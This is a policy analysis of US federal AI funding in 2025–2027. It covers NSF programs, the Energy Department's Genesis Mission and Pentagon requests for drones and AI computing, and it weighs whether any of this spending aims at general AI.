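The request would also change where the AI money goes. In fiscal 2025, the computing directorate's budget was nearly as large as the AI total. The 2027 request for AI exceeds the directorate's whole budget by $309 million, so at least 47% of the AI money would have to go through other parts of NSF. Several of those parts describe AI mainly as a tool. The geosciences directorate, for instance, wants better methods for studying the Earth and finding minerals, and the education directorate wants to use AI in teaching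 and prepare students for jobs that involve it.

The innovation directorate, which helps turn research into products, would start several new programs. One is AI-Ready America, a $25 million program that teaches people and businesses to use AI. Another would spend $50 million on AI test beds, which NSF says will help researchers design, evaluate and deploy AI systems in realistic settings. The request also includes work for the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, mainly large scientific datasets and automated experiments.

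### Research institutes and open models

The National AI Research Institutes are NSF's main long-term centers for AI. The agency counted 22 in 2025, with 334 participating academic institutions and about $41 million in support from other sources. Each institute is supposed to advance basic knowledge of AI, apply it to a practical problem and train new researchers.

The institutes' names suggest that most focus on a particular use or field. Five concern education, and others cover weather and the environment, chemistry, astronomy, computer networks, cybersecurity and care for people at home. Two have broader subjects: the Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning in Texas, and Columbia University's institute for artificial and natural intelligence. The names are only a rough guide, since a chemistry institute may well invent a general learning method.

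NSF expects to spend about $200 million in fiscal 2027 on all its center programs, which cover the AI institutes as well as biology, materials and quantum research. Its AI chapter does not give a separate total for the institutes. New investments will go to AI for science and to the overlap between AI and quantum research.

NSF has also paid directly for the development of AI models. In August 2025, it announced $75 million for the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, to develop open models for scientific research, and Nvidia added support worth $77 million. "Open" means other researchers can download the models and study how Ai2 made them. Companies usually keep the details of their best models secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to explain or reproduce the models' results.

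This project is the closest NSF's AI work comes to funding general capability, because a model that can read papers, interpret images and write code is useful in many fields. But its stated aim is only to build tools for scientists, and NSF funded it as research infrastructure. The sum is also modest for a multiyear effort to build large models, and the program that funded it expects to make no new awards in fiscal 2026 or 2027.

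A smaller amount of funding supports open-source technology, and the description does not limit it to AI. The request would cut this funding from $43 million to $22 million.

### A cut that Congress has already rejected once

The size of the proposed cut to NSF depends on the baseline. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) compares the $3.96 billion request with the $8.75 billion Congress enacted for fiscal 2026, a fall of 54.7%. NSF compares it with $8.83 billion for fiscal 2025, while other documents give that year's total as $9.06 billion. The Congressional Research Service (2026) attributes the difference between the two fiscal 2025 figures to $234 million for construction projects, which Congress designated as emergency funding and the President then canceled.

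The request also includes $900 million for an Antarctic research ship, to be paid for outside the annual spending bills. Counting the ship brings the total to $4.86 billion and makes the cut look smaller, but none of the ship money would support AI research.

NSF estimates that, with the cut, it would make 2,100 research grants in fiscal 2027, compared with 5,800 under its 2025 plan, and would fund 7% of research proposals, down from 18%. The number of graduate students it supports would drop from 40,200 to 13,000. This would be a problem for any long-term AI strategy, since companies and universities both recruit these students.

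Congress refused a nearly identical request for fiscal 2026. It also told NSF to distribute money fairly among its basic research directorates and, according to the University of Colorado, barred the agency from cutting any of them by more than 5%. Measured against the 2025 plan, that limit would keep the computing directorate's budget at or above about $886 million. It also made it harder for NSF to cut other sciences sharply to pay for an AI expansion. Lawmakers wanted to preserve a broad research agency and gave NAIRR a small amount of money within it.

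Congress has not enacted a full-year NSF budget for fiscal 2027, and the stopgap rate is about $8.75 billion a year. If Congress again rejects the proposed cut to NSF's overall budget, the agency's final AI funding could be much higher than the $655 million requested.

Money approved by Congress does not always reach the research it was meant for. Government Executive reports that NSF began ending large numbers of grants in April 2025, after the administration's cost-cutting office judged them too focused on diversity. Some of those grants involved AI, including work on detecting deepfakes.

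### Could basic research lead to general AI?

Most of the spending that NSF itemizes falls outside general capability under the four-way test.

| Program | Amount and status | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | $30 million, enacted for FY2026 | Infrastructure |
| NAIRR operations center | $35 million over five years, awarded | Infrastructure |
| Leadership-Class Computing Facility | $81 million, requested for FY2027 | Infrastructure |
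| AI research institutes | Part of about $200 million for all centers, planned for FY2027 | Mostly applications, with some basic research |
| AI-Ready America | $25 million, requested for FY2027 | Application, through training |
| Test beds | $50 million, requested for FY2027 | Measurement and application |
| Ai2's open models | $75 million, awarded in 2025 | Infrastructure, with some general capability |

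Basic research on learning and reasoning is harder to classify. NSF plans to fund work on machine learning, language, vision, the theory of AI, and "architectures beyond deep learning", meaning alternatives to the methods behind current models. It also lists research on how to interpret and control AI systems, which belongs under measurement and oversight. The request does not divide the $655 million among these subjects.

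Such research could matter a great deal for AGI even if no grant mentions it. NSF supported Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton's early work on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. AI companies now use the technique to train their most capable general-purpose models. A similar grant today might study how a neural network can keep learning after its initial training. That would address a weakness in GPT-5, which scored zero on long-term memory in Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

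NSF says that NAIRR helps build "foundational AI capabilities long before they are commercially viable". In its budget request, the agency adds that basic research keeps AI development from depending only on short-term market forces. Both statements suggest that NSF means to complement industry by funding work that companies neglect.

A grant on continual learning could also improve a robot that monitors crops or a program that tracks a patient's illness, so on its own it would not be evidence that the government is aiming for AGI. NSF mostly funds separate teams that choose their own problems, and its AI plans set no goal of combining a broad range of abilities in one system.

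The pattern of proposed cuts also weighs against an AGI aim. If the White House saw university research as an important route to AGI, it would probably protect the computing directorate, which funds much of the relevant basic research. Its request would instead cut that directorate's research funding by 68%, although officials may expect companies to do the work.

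## What does the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission pay for?

The Genesis Mission pays for AI tools that help scientists and engineers with specific problems, such as running a fusion reactor or finding minerals, and for the computers and data those tools need. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it and contributes the supercomputers, particle accelerators and experimental data of its 17 national laboratories.

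The mission's stated goal is faster research. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, as an order for a crash program to build AGI might well do too.

### The goal and the platform

The mission is supposed to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. That would take steady growth of about 7% a year, though there is no agreed way to measure scientific productivity. In *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, the Washington think tank IFP urges the department to set outcomes that Congress can check. IFP also notes that the department gave Genesis 26 "challenges", drawn largely from projects already under way at the laboratories, whereas the Manhattan Project had one goal.

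Some of the challenges have numerical targets. One team would use AI to build nuclear plants at least twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. Another would make decisions about the electricity grid 20 to 100 times faster. Other challenges cover fusion, water supply, nuclear cleanup, critical minerals and digitizing eighty years of paper records. In July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) extended the effort to other agencies, adding challenges in areas such as childhood cancer, veterans' health and the design of weapons components.

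The teams are meant to share what the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes as the world's most powerful scientific platform. Its main parts are supercomputers, datasets, AI models and automated laboratories. A computing network called the American Science Cloud will connect them.

Suppose a team wants a cobalt-free battery material. A model trained on past measurements proposes several hundred compounds, and a supercomputer simulates them and rules out most. A robotic laboratory then makes and tests the rest. The results are added to the model's training data, so its next proposals should be better. Researchers call this a closed loop, and much of the hoped-for gain in productivity would come from running it with little human labor.

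The Biden administration had proposed a similar program, Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). A 2024 Senate bill would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for it for five years, but the bill never passed, and IFP writes that FASST never got beyond planning. Because two administrations with very different views on AI regulation both wanted the national laboratories to build AI for science, Genesis is weaker evidence of a new aim than its launch suggested.

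### The money, by legal status

Officials and reporters cite many funding figures for the mission. The rows below overlap, so adding them up would count some money more than once.

| Sum | Purpose | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| $150 million | Civilian AI for science at the Department of Energy | Enacted in the 2025 reconciliation law |
| $115 million | The department's nuclear weapons agency | Enacted in the same law |
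| $320 million | The American Science Cloud and AI models | Awards announced in December 2025 |
| $293 million | Research teams working on the challenges | Call for proposals; the department selected 278 projects in July 2026 |
| More than $5 billion | Contributions from more than 15 agencies | Announced in July 2026; partly depends on future appropriations |
| $159 million | Twelve larger research projects | Awards announced in October 2026 |
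| $2.5 billion | Computing, access to models and other help from industry | Private pledges |
| $1.2 billion | A new Office of AI and Quantum | Requested for FY2027; both chambers rejected it |
| About $467.8 million | Genesis work in three offices | Ceiling in a Senate draft for FY2027 |

Only the first two rows show money that Congress appropriated specifically for this type of work. Congress passed the reconciliation law in July 2025, more than four months before the mission existed, so even that $265 million shows support for AI in science rather than for Genesis itself.

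*Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the $320 million went largely to national laboratories. It included $30 million for work on AI models at Argonne National Laboratory. FedScoop reported that Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and the mission's director, told Congress the awards would start the science cloud and the "Transformational Model Consortia". The consortia will turn the laboratories' old research data into training material for new models.

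The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 278 projects selected in July, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4. The largest project would receive $60 million over three years to speed up the construction of nuclear facilities and reduce their costs. The department warns that selection does not commit it to fund a project, since it must still negotiate terms and can withdraw, so at that stage the money had been neither obligated nor spent.

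In October, the Department of Energy added 12 "Phase II" projects, averaging about $13 million each, and six smaller ones. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) describes them as "Super Intelligence" projects, using the new federal term for AI.

It is unclear how much of the $159 million came out of the original $293 million. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) reports that Gil announced more than $250 million from the department's budget for the research awards. If that covered only the July projects, at least $116 million of the October money must have been in addition to the original $293 million.

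Industry's $2.5 billion is larger than any sum the department has awarded. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the $2.5 billion consists of computing, access to models, tokens (the units companies use to bill for language models) and other help. Google's share includes $40 million in tokens and cloud credits. As with donations to NAIRR, the stated value may exceed the companies' costs.

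In return, members of the department's industry consortium gain access to federal data, expertise and equipment, according to IFP. It reports that at least 24 organizations, including Nvidia and the frontier labs OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed agreements with the department. Some of the federal data might help a company improve its general-purpose models. That would be a federal contribution to general AI that doesn't appear in any budget line, though nothing suggests that this is the purpose of the agreements.

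### How much of the $5 billion is new?

The White House's figure covers "Federal commitments", which include research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities. Its announcement does not break the total down by agency or by year.

According to AIP's newsletter, the Pentagon said it was on track to commit more than $200 million from fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion from fiscal 2027, and NASA's administrator estimated a contribution of more than $100 million over the next few years. With the Energy Department's $250 million, that comes to about $1.85 billion, or 37% of $5 billion. If the White House counted all of these sums, roughly $3.15 billion remains unexplained.

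The Pentagon's $1.3 billion is the largest contribution and the least certain. It depends on fiscal 2027 appropriations, which Congress had not finished when the White House made the announcement and still has not finished. Without the Pentagon's money, the named contributions total about $550 million, and part of NASA's share is also for future years.

Some contributions may be things the government already owns. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs will supply health records and genetic data from its Million Veteran Program, and NASA will supply more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft. This data could be extremely useful, but taxpayers paid for it years ago, so if the $5 billion includes a value for it, part of that total is not new spending.

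The wider research budget also makes a large increase in funding unlikely. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told lawmakers on the day of the mission's July summit that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. An agency with a shrinking budget can still put more into AI, but it has to take the money from something else or relabel existing work.

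The $5 billion announced is a poor measure of what the mission added to federal AI spending, because only the $265 million from the reconciliation law, about 5% of the total, is clearly new federal money. The new share could be higher if agencies received increases for particular programs.

### Did the mission take money from other research?

The Genesis Mission gives out hundreds of millions of dollars with little new funding, and critics have charged that the department took the money from other science. In November 2026, Gil disputed reports that the office was diverting research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

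IFP's account of the funding gives the charge some support. Most of the money for the first awards came from the department's regular appropriations or from funds that laboratories set aside for research they choose. The department's Office of Science, which pays for most of its basic research, had almost no extra money to give. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* shows that the office's budget rose about 0.1%, from $8.24 billion in fiscal 2025 to $8.25 billion in fiscal 2026.

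But funding Genesis from the regular budget doesn't necessarily take money from other scientists. If a laboratory team has used machine learning to steer particle beams since 2022 and the department renews its grant as a Genesis project, the mission's total grows without anyone losing funding. The department would be diverting money if it instead ended a chemistry grant to pay for a new AI team.

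The totals allow either explanation. The December awards and the call for proposals together come to $613 million. Even if all of the $265 million went into them, about $350 million, spread over several years, had to come from elsewhere. The department reported $646 million of AI research to NITRD for fiscal 2025 alone, so it could have covered the gap by renaming existing AI work. IFP describes some of the money as going to "ongoing efforts", which suggests that at least part of the mission consists of renamed projects. Settling the dispute would require comparing what each research program funded before and after the mission began.

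The White House's fiscal 2027 budget request is clearer evidence of a shift. Zhang (2026), in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*, reports that it would cut the Office of Science by 13% and the office's biological and environmental research by 54%. Much of the remaining biological and environmental work would focus on using AI and working with Genesis. The department also proposed consolidating the computing division's core research to spend more on AI, quantum information and high-performance computing. Liu (2026), in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, had already described such cuts as an obstacle to the mission.

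Researchers have asked for AI money in addition to their existing funding. In a September letter, the Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), which represents universities, companies and laboratories, urged the administration to request at least $10 billion for the Office of Science in fiscal 2028, with the physical sciences and other core fields as the top priority. Separately, it suggested up to $5 billion from unspent or supplemental funds for AI, quantum technology, fusion and laboratory upgrades. The coalition lobbies for science funding and has reason to ask for both, but the letter shows that its members do not regard AI projects as a substitute for basic research.

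### The $1.2 billion request

The President's fiscal 2027 budget, released in April 2026, proposed $1.2 billion for the Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which the department had created in late 2025. The office would coordinate the Genesis Mission and support new supercomputers. It had no appropriation of its own in fiscal 2026.

The White House wanted to take the $1.2 billion from unspent funds in the 2021 infrastructure law instead of asking Congress for new money. The law had set those funds aside for "hydrogen hubs", regional networks of companies that make and use hydrogen. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) describes this as part of a larger proposal to transfer $4.7 billion from the law, with the other $3.5 billion going to coal, gas, nuclear and other power plants that can run around the clock. Because the money already existed,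 the $1.2 billion did not appear in the department's headline total.

The House Appropriations Committee (2026) left both transfers out of the bill it sent to the full House on May 22, and it did not count them as part of the President's request.

The House Appropriations Committee majority's summary lists furthering the President's Genesis order among the bill's achievements, and *Takeaways from the House Energy-Water spending bill* (Picon, 2026) reports that the bill would increase spending that supports AI. But the committee wanted more detail on the mission's costs and infrastructure needs, according to the American Geophysical Union's summary (AGU, 2026).

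In its draft published on November 12, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) also declined to give the new office $1.2 billion. Wilkinson reports that the committee instead recommended a ceiling of roughly $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. That is 39% of the White House's figure, but the White House's request would have added money from outside the regular budget. The ceiling limits how much of their money the three offices may use for the mission, so it could protect other research as much as it supports AI.

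As of early December 2026, there is no final outcome, and the department and its laboratories are operating at fiscal 2026 levels under the stopgap law. Another stopgap would probably leave the new office without its own money, because funding it would be a new start. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission's impact is limited by funding and that there is "no bigger priority in my life than Congress."

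The President and Congress showed different priorities. The White House proposed cutting the Office of Science by $1.11 billion and spending $1.2 billion on AI and quantum computing, so the two changes nearly cancel out. The House committee would keep most of the environmental research the White House wanted to cut, funding it at $800 million instead of the requested $396 million, and would give the new office nothing. Congress had made a similar choice about NSF.

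The committees may have refused for reasons other than opposition to AI. A member could have opposed the $1.2 billion to save a hydrogen project in their state or district, or to avoid paying for a new office whose costs were vague. Respect for the infrastructure law is a less likely motive in the House, because the same bill would revoke $2.8 billion of the department's money from that law, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats.

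The White House described the $1.2 billion as support for scientific computers and quantum research, so neither the proposal nor its rejection was a decision about whether to fund AGI.

### Who pays for the supercomputers?

The request named three new machines: Lux at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and Equinox and Solstice at Argonne. The chipmaker AMD is the main partner for Lux, while Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle are Argonne's partners for the other two. The laboratories planned to start using Lux and Equinox in 2026.

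The department has usually bought its supercomputers outright, but this time it is sharing the cost with companies. When it announced the AMD partnership in October 2025, an official told Reuters that the companies would supply the machines and the capital, the department would host them, and both sides would share the computing power. The budget request fits that arrangement. Zhang reports that the $1.2 billion would have paid for running the facilities, upgrading the laboratories' infrastructure, and new work on quantum computing. Without that money, the laboratories may have to pay more of these costs from their existing budgets or depend more on their partners.

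Solstice is far larger than anything NAIRR offers. Nvidia announced that it would have 100,000 of the company's Blackwell chips, compared with 10,000 for Equinox. If each chip sustains 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, three months on the whole machine, or about 7.8 million seconds, would provide

100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × (7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 7.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

That is about 40 times Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4. A government that controlled all of Solstice would have enough computing power to train a strong general-purpose model, but it would also need suitable data and a large team of specialists.

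Solstice still counts as infrastructure under the four-way test, because the request describes it as a machine for science and does not reserve a substantial share for building a general system. But a company could use its part of such a machine to train a commercial model, and public money for electricity and buildings would then indirectly support general capability. Published terms on how the partners divide the computing time and what each may do with it would be much better evidence than the number of chips.

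IFP doubts that the department should try to lead in computing, since companies have put more than $100 billion into new data centers. It suggests the government might do better as a coordinator that takes on technical risks. Sharing the machines moves the department toward that role.

### Three projects from the October awards

The first project belongs to Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a Massachusetts company building a demonstration fusion machine called SPARC. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei to release energy, which requires holding an extremely hot gas in place with magnets. The company will build a "digital twin", a detailed computer model of the machine. Operators can test a change in magnet current on the twin before trying it on SPARC, then use measurements from SPARC to correct the twin's errors. This project is an application because even a perfect twin would model only one fusion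 machine.

The University of Washington leads a project on enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. An enzyme starts as a chain of amino acids, and their order determines how the chain folds. Working enzymes move between several folded shapes, but designers often aim for only one. The team wants to model all the shapes a given chain can take, which should make it easier to design enzymes that work.

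The department calls these tools "foundational" because other biologists could use them to make drugs, fuels or materials. They have many uses within biochemistry, but the model couldn't help repair an engine or review a contract. This project is also an application, though it would be partly infrastructure if the team releases the tools.

The third project, MOAT-Core, comes closest to generality. Led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, it will develop a shared AI platform to design particle accelerators and run them autonomously. Operators must adjust an accelerator's many magnets and other parts together, and settings that suit one machine may fail on another. Software that worked across laboratories would have to adapt to unfamiliar equipment, an ability that matters for general intelligence. But the equipment would always be an accelerator, and the goal would be a better beam. MOAT-Core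 is partly an application and partly shared infrastructure.

### Do the models and agents come close to general capability?

Apart from its individual projects, the mission plans to develop two kinds of technology with broader uses. According to the Department of Energy's fiscal 2027 request, the mission will train "scientific foundation models" and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

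A foundation model is a large model that developers train once on a wide range of data and then adapt to many tasks. The language models behind commercial chatbots are examples. A scientific foundation model might learn from measurements of materials and then predict their strength, conductivity or melting point. One Genesis challenge would train models on particle collisions, nuclear decays and surveys of the universe together. Such models would cover a wide span of physics, but knowledge of physics alone would not give them the range that Hendrycks and colleagues test.

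The mission covers many more fields than any one of its models. IFP argues that commercial language models alone cannot meet the mission's goals and that many of the challenges need purpose-built models. Twenty-six specialized systems do not amount to one general system, because no single one of them can do the work of all the others.

Agents are a stronger candidate for work toward AGI. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as databases and simulation software. A research agent might read the literature on a catalyst, form a hypothesis, run a simulation, book time on an instrument and revise the hypothesis if the results contradict it. These steps require different abilities. An agent that could do this in any science without being redesigned would be a large step toward AGI.

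Gil, the under secretary, described the ambition in similar terms in an interview (Nuwer, 2026, *Darío Gil*), speaking of systems that can "learn, adapt, reason and experiment, not just calculate". He was comparing AI and quantum computers with telescopes and microscopes, as instruments for scientists, although his words could also describe general intelligence.

The published milestones are narrower than that language. They concern cheaper reactors, faster grid decisions and better accelerators, and none involves comparing an AI system with adults across a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. Funding for building models is also limited. The fiscal 2027 request continues the science cloud and the model consortium, the Department of Energy's main means of developing scientific AI models, but the December awards gave Argonne only $30 million for its part in that work. The mission meets none of the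 conditions set earlier for evidence of an AGI aim, although Solstice could supply the computing for one.

The Genesis Mission could still bring AGI closer indirectly, though none of its 26 challenges is about improving AI methods in general. One challenge uses AI to design better chips and another to improve data centers, and general-purpose AI depends on both. Agents that can run chemistry experiments might also help automate AI research.

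Much of the general-purpose AI in Genesis will come from companies. The department promises its research teams access to advanced models from industry partners, which the teams can use to write code, search papers and direct more specialized tools. The department is adapting general-purpose AI to its own scientific work and leaving most of the work of making it more general to the companies that supply it.

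## What does the Pentagon buy when it buys AI?

Most of the money the Pentagon requests for "AI and autonomy" would pay for drones, drone defenses, and the supplies and people needed to operate them. It also requested $46 billion for AI computing in fiscal 2027, far more than any civilian agency has requested for AI. Its agreements with companies that build general-purpose models are worth much less than either request.

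### The $13.4 billion for autonomy

The fiscal 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that $9.4 billion of it was for unmanned aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground vehicles. Another $1.2 billion was for "enabling capabilities" such as autonomy software. Vehicles therefore made up about 90% of the total and software and other enabling work about 9%, which don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

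The $13.4 billion that CDO Magazine (2025) called an investment in "artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy" was spread across many budget lines, although the magazine wrote that the Pentagon had given these technologies a dedicated line for the first time. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, found the money by searching the budget for the terms "autonomy", "autonomous" and "remotely operated". The last term can cover drones that contain no AI, because a soldier can fly a remotely operated drone with a video link and a joystick.

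The total also includes the full price of vehicles. Suppose the Navy orders an unmanned boat for $5 million, and the software that steers it accounts for $400,000 of the price. The whole $5 million counts as autonomy, including the hull, engine and radar. A second boat needs another hull, engine and radar, but the Navy can copy the software at almost no cost. Software therefore makes up a smaller share of a fleet's cost as the fleet grows, even if the software makes the fleet useful.

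CDO Magazine lists a separate $200 million for "AI and automation technologies", which is closer to what most people mean by AI. It is about 1.5% of the autonomy figure.

The $13.4 billion is a sum across 348 budget lines, so the fiscal 2026 appropriations law has no single figure to compare it with. One part that is easy to trace is the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon office that tests and integrates drones, which received $225.9 million for the year, according to Task & Purpose. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the group absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era program to buy thousands of cheap drones, mainly for use in the Pacific.

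### What $53.6 billion would buy

For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for an initiative called Drone Dominance, which news reports usually describe as DAWG's budget. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), titled with the administration's new name for the Defense Department, also includes $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems, such as a drone that refuels aircraft. The total of $74.2 billion is about five and a half times the fiscal 2026 autonomy request.

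The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the $53.6 billion into five parts.

| Part | Request, $ billions | Share | What the money would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases | 16.9 | 31% | Unmanned systems for air, land, sea and underwater |
| Counter-drone defenses | 14.4 | 27% | Interceptors and fixed defenses, with protection for more than 250 sites |
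| Contested logistics | 13.5 | 25% | Leased sites, thousands of container platforms and commercial transport |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | 8% | Software, controls and interfaces that let drones work together |
| Force generation | 4.3 | 8% | Staff, training, exercises and upkeep |

Software again gets less than a tenth of the money. Logistics would cost three times as much as the software that coordinates the drones, because drones in the Pacific need somewhere to land, spare parts and a way to reach the fight.

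Collaborative autonomy includes "intent-based tasking". For example, an officer might tell a group of drones to watch a harbor until morning, and the software would decide where each drone goes and when it returns to recharge. That takes planning and some understanding of instructions, both of which a general system would also need. But the software would need to do this only for military vehicles, so it counts as an application under the four-way test, like the rest of Drone Dominance.

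Comparisons with earlier years exaggerate the increase. The $53.6 billion request is 237 times what DAWG received in fiscal 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), which puts the figure at $54.6 billion, suggests it may be the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office. But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the new figure combines unmanned efforts across purchasing, operations, training and upkeep. Much of that work was already under way in other offices.

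The Association of Defense Communities' *Proposed Budget Provides $54 Billion to Drone Development* (2026) reports that the group would have five years to spend the money but could finish in two. Spread evenly over five years, the money would be about $10.7 billion a year.

### Computers for military AI

The same request included $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", mostly computers that the government would own. That is about 16 times the amount for all AI research in the President's fiscal 2026 request, by NITRD's count. The $4.2 billion that Defence Blog reported for a program of the same name appears to be one procurement line within the $46 billion.

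The Pentagon describes its current computing as "fragmented, disconnected" clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most AI runs on, which different offices bought as they needed them. It wants to replace this arrangement with large regional centers in the United States and abroad, and with smaller computers in shipping containers that troops could use in the field. Some of the money would go to facilities that contractors own and run.

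The largest identifiable piece is the AI Arsenal. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) request $29.5 billion for it. The money would pay for data centers at several sites, approved for secret intelligence work, and for the GPUs and AI supercomputers to fill them. According to a Pentagon official in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, the new infrastructure would support AI across the federal government as well as the military.

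The arsenal would be large enough to train very capable models. Assume that one installed chip costs $80,000, including its share of the network, building and power equipment. Then $29.5 billion would buy about 370,000 chips, nearly four times as many as Solstice, the largest machine planned for the Genesis Mission. With each chip sustaining 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, three months of work would provide

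370,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × (7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 2.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations,

or roughly 140 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Hardened buildings cost more than ordinary ones, and the chips would sit at several sites, so the usable figure for one training run would be lower.

This is the first federal budget line large enough to pay for several frontier models. The Pentagon also writes that the regional centers would support a "strategic training core", but doesn't explain what it would train there. It could use the core to train a general model from scratch, adapt a commercial model to classified data, or train hundreds of small programs to recognize ships in satellite pictures.

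The stated purpose is to meet the department's "accelerating mission demands" and save money by buying chips in bulk. The Pentagon sets no milestone for general ability and reserves none of the machines for building a general system, so the $46 billion counts as infrastructure. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon was already hurrying to use commercial models in battle management, threat detection and supply chains, and these uses alone could require a large number of chips.

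The regular budget also doesn't seem to fit a long-term plan to compete with frontier labs. The Pentagon's ordinary procurement account lists the arsenal under "Strategy Development", with no money for fiscal 2027. The whole account, which also covers many other purchases, would receive $190 million in fiscal 2028 and $135 million in 2029. Staying at the frontier would require new chips every few years, and the account is too small to pay for them. The Pentagon could still ask for more money outside the regular budget, as it did this time.

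Reports of a larger AI total usually include military networks. MeriTalk reports $58.5 billion for AI and "joint command and control", the systems commanders use to share information and direct forces. That total includes the $46 billion for computing. The rest supports systems such as Maven, which searches images and other data for possible targets, and the Joint Fires Network, which helps different units coordinate attacks.

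### What has Congress funded?

Congress has enacted none of the $53.6 billion for drones or the $46 billion for computing. The Pentagon requested both as "mandatory" money from a new reconciliation law, rather than "discretionary" money from the annual appropriations bills. Its total request was $1.45 trillion, including $350 billion through reconciliation. In a briefing quoted by the Congressional Research Service, acting comptroller Jules Hurst said the reconciliation money was for "kind of a one-time plus up".

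By August 2026, three of the four congressional committees that write defense bills had finished their versions, and none had dealt with the $350 billion, according to Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 Spending Plans* (2026).

The Senate Appropriations Committee then moved nearly $69 billion of the requested mandatory money into its draft of the regular defense bill. The committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. That includes an extra $3 billion for DAWG, about 6% of the Drone Dominance request. The committee wants drones funded in the base budget, and it spread the money among the military services.

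Little of the $69 billion can be for AI computing. About $56 billion appears to go to new multiyear munitions contracts ($40.6 billion), missile defense ($9.4 billion) and F-35 fighters ($5.7 billion). That leaves roughly $13 billion for everything else, including the drones, while the request for computing alone was $46 billion.

The Senate Appropriations Committee objected more to the type of funding than to AI. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee argues that manufacturers invest when they can expect steady orders, which one-time funding does not guarantee. It adds that almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had obligated only half of its money from that law. Stopgap laws also do not extend programs funded through reconciliation, so the current one gives the AI Arsenal no funding.

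A new reconciliation law is now unlikely because Democrats won the House in November. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon's $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* had predicted before the midterm elections that they would block one if they won either chamber. The remaining chance is a deal in December. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported on December 3 in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that senators were discussing a package with another stopgap, the yearly defense policy bill and some new Pentagon money, including funds to replace used munitions. The senators had not agreed on a full-year defense budget.

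In June, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that if reconciliation failed, the Pentagon could buy fewer "exquisite" weapons, meaning expensive advanced ones, and spend the savings on cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Budgets seldom come with such a clear statement of the alternative. His remarks show a strong preference for drones over other weapons, but they don't show how much the Pentagon would give up for general AI.

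### The Chief Digital and AI Office

The Pentagon set up the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in 2022 to spread data and AI tools through the military. Its money comes from several accounts, so no single budget line gives its total. A search by name can wrongly suggest that the office has no funding, because HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* shows a request of $0.0 million for fiscal 2026. That figure covers only one research line, for management support.

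The office made the Pentagon's best-known agreements with frontier labs. In July 2025, it announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, a month after OpenAI received one. Each award was worth up to $200 million, and the companies were to develop AI agents for military and office work.

A ceiling, like a contract's potential value, only limits what the government may spend. When the Pentagon signed with OpenAI, it expected the work to finish in July 2026 and obligated $1,999,998, or about 1% of the ceiling. For the other three companies, the July announcement gave only ceilings. The four agreements could have cost up to $800 million, but the Pentagon announced a firm commitment of only about $2 million. Later orders may have raised that amount.

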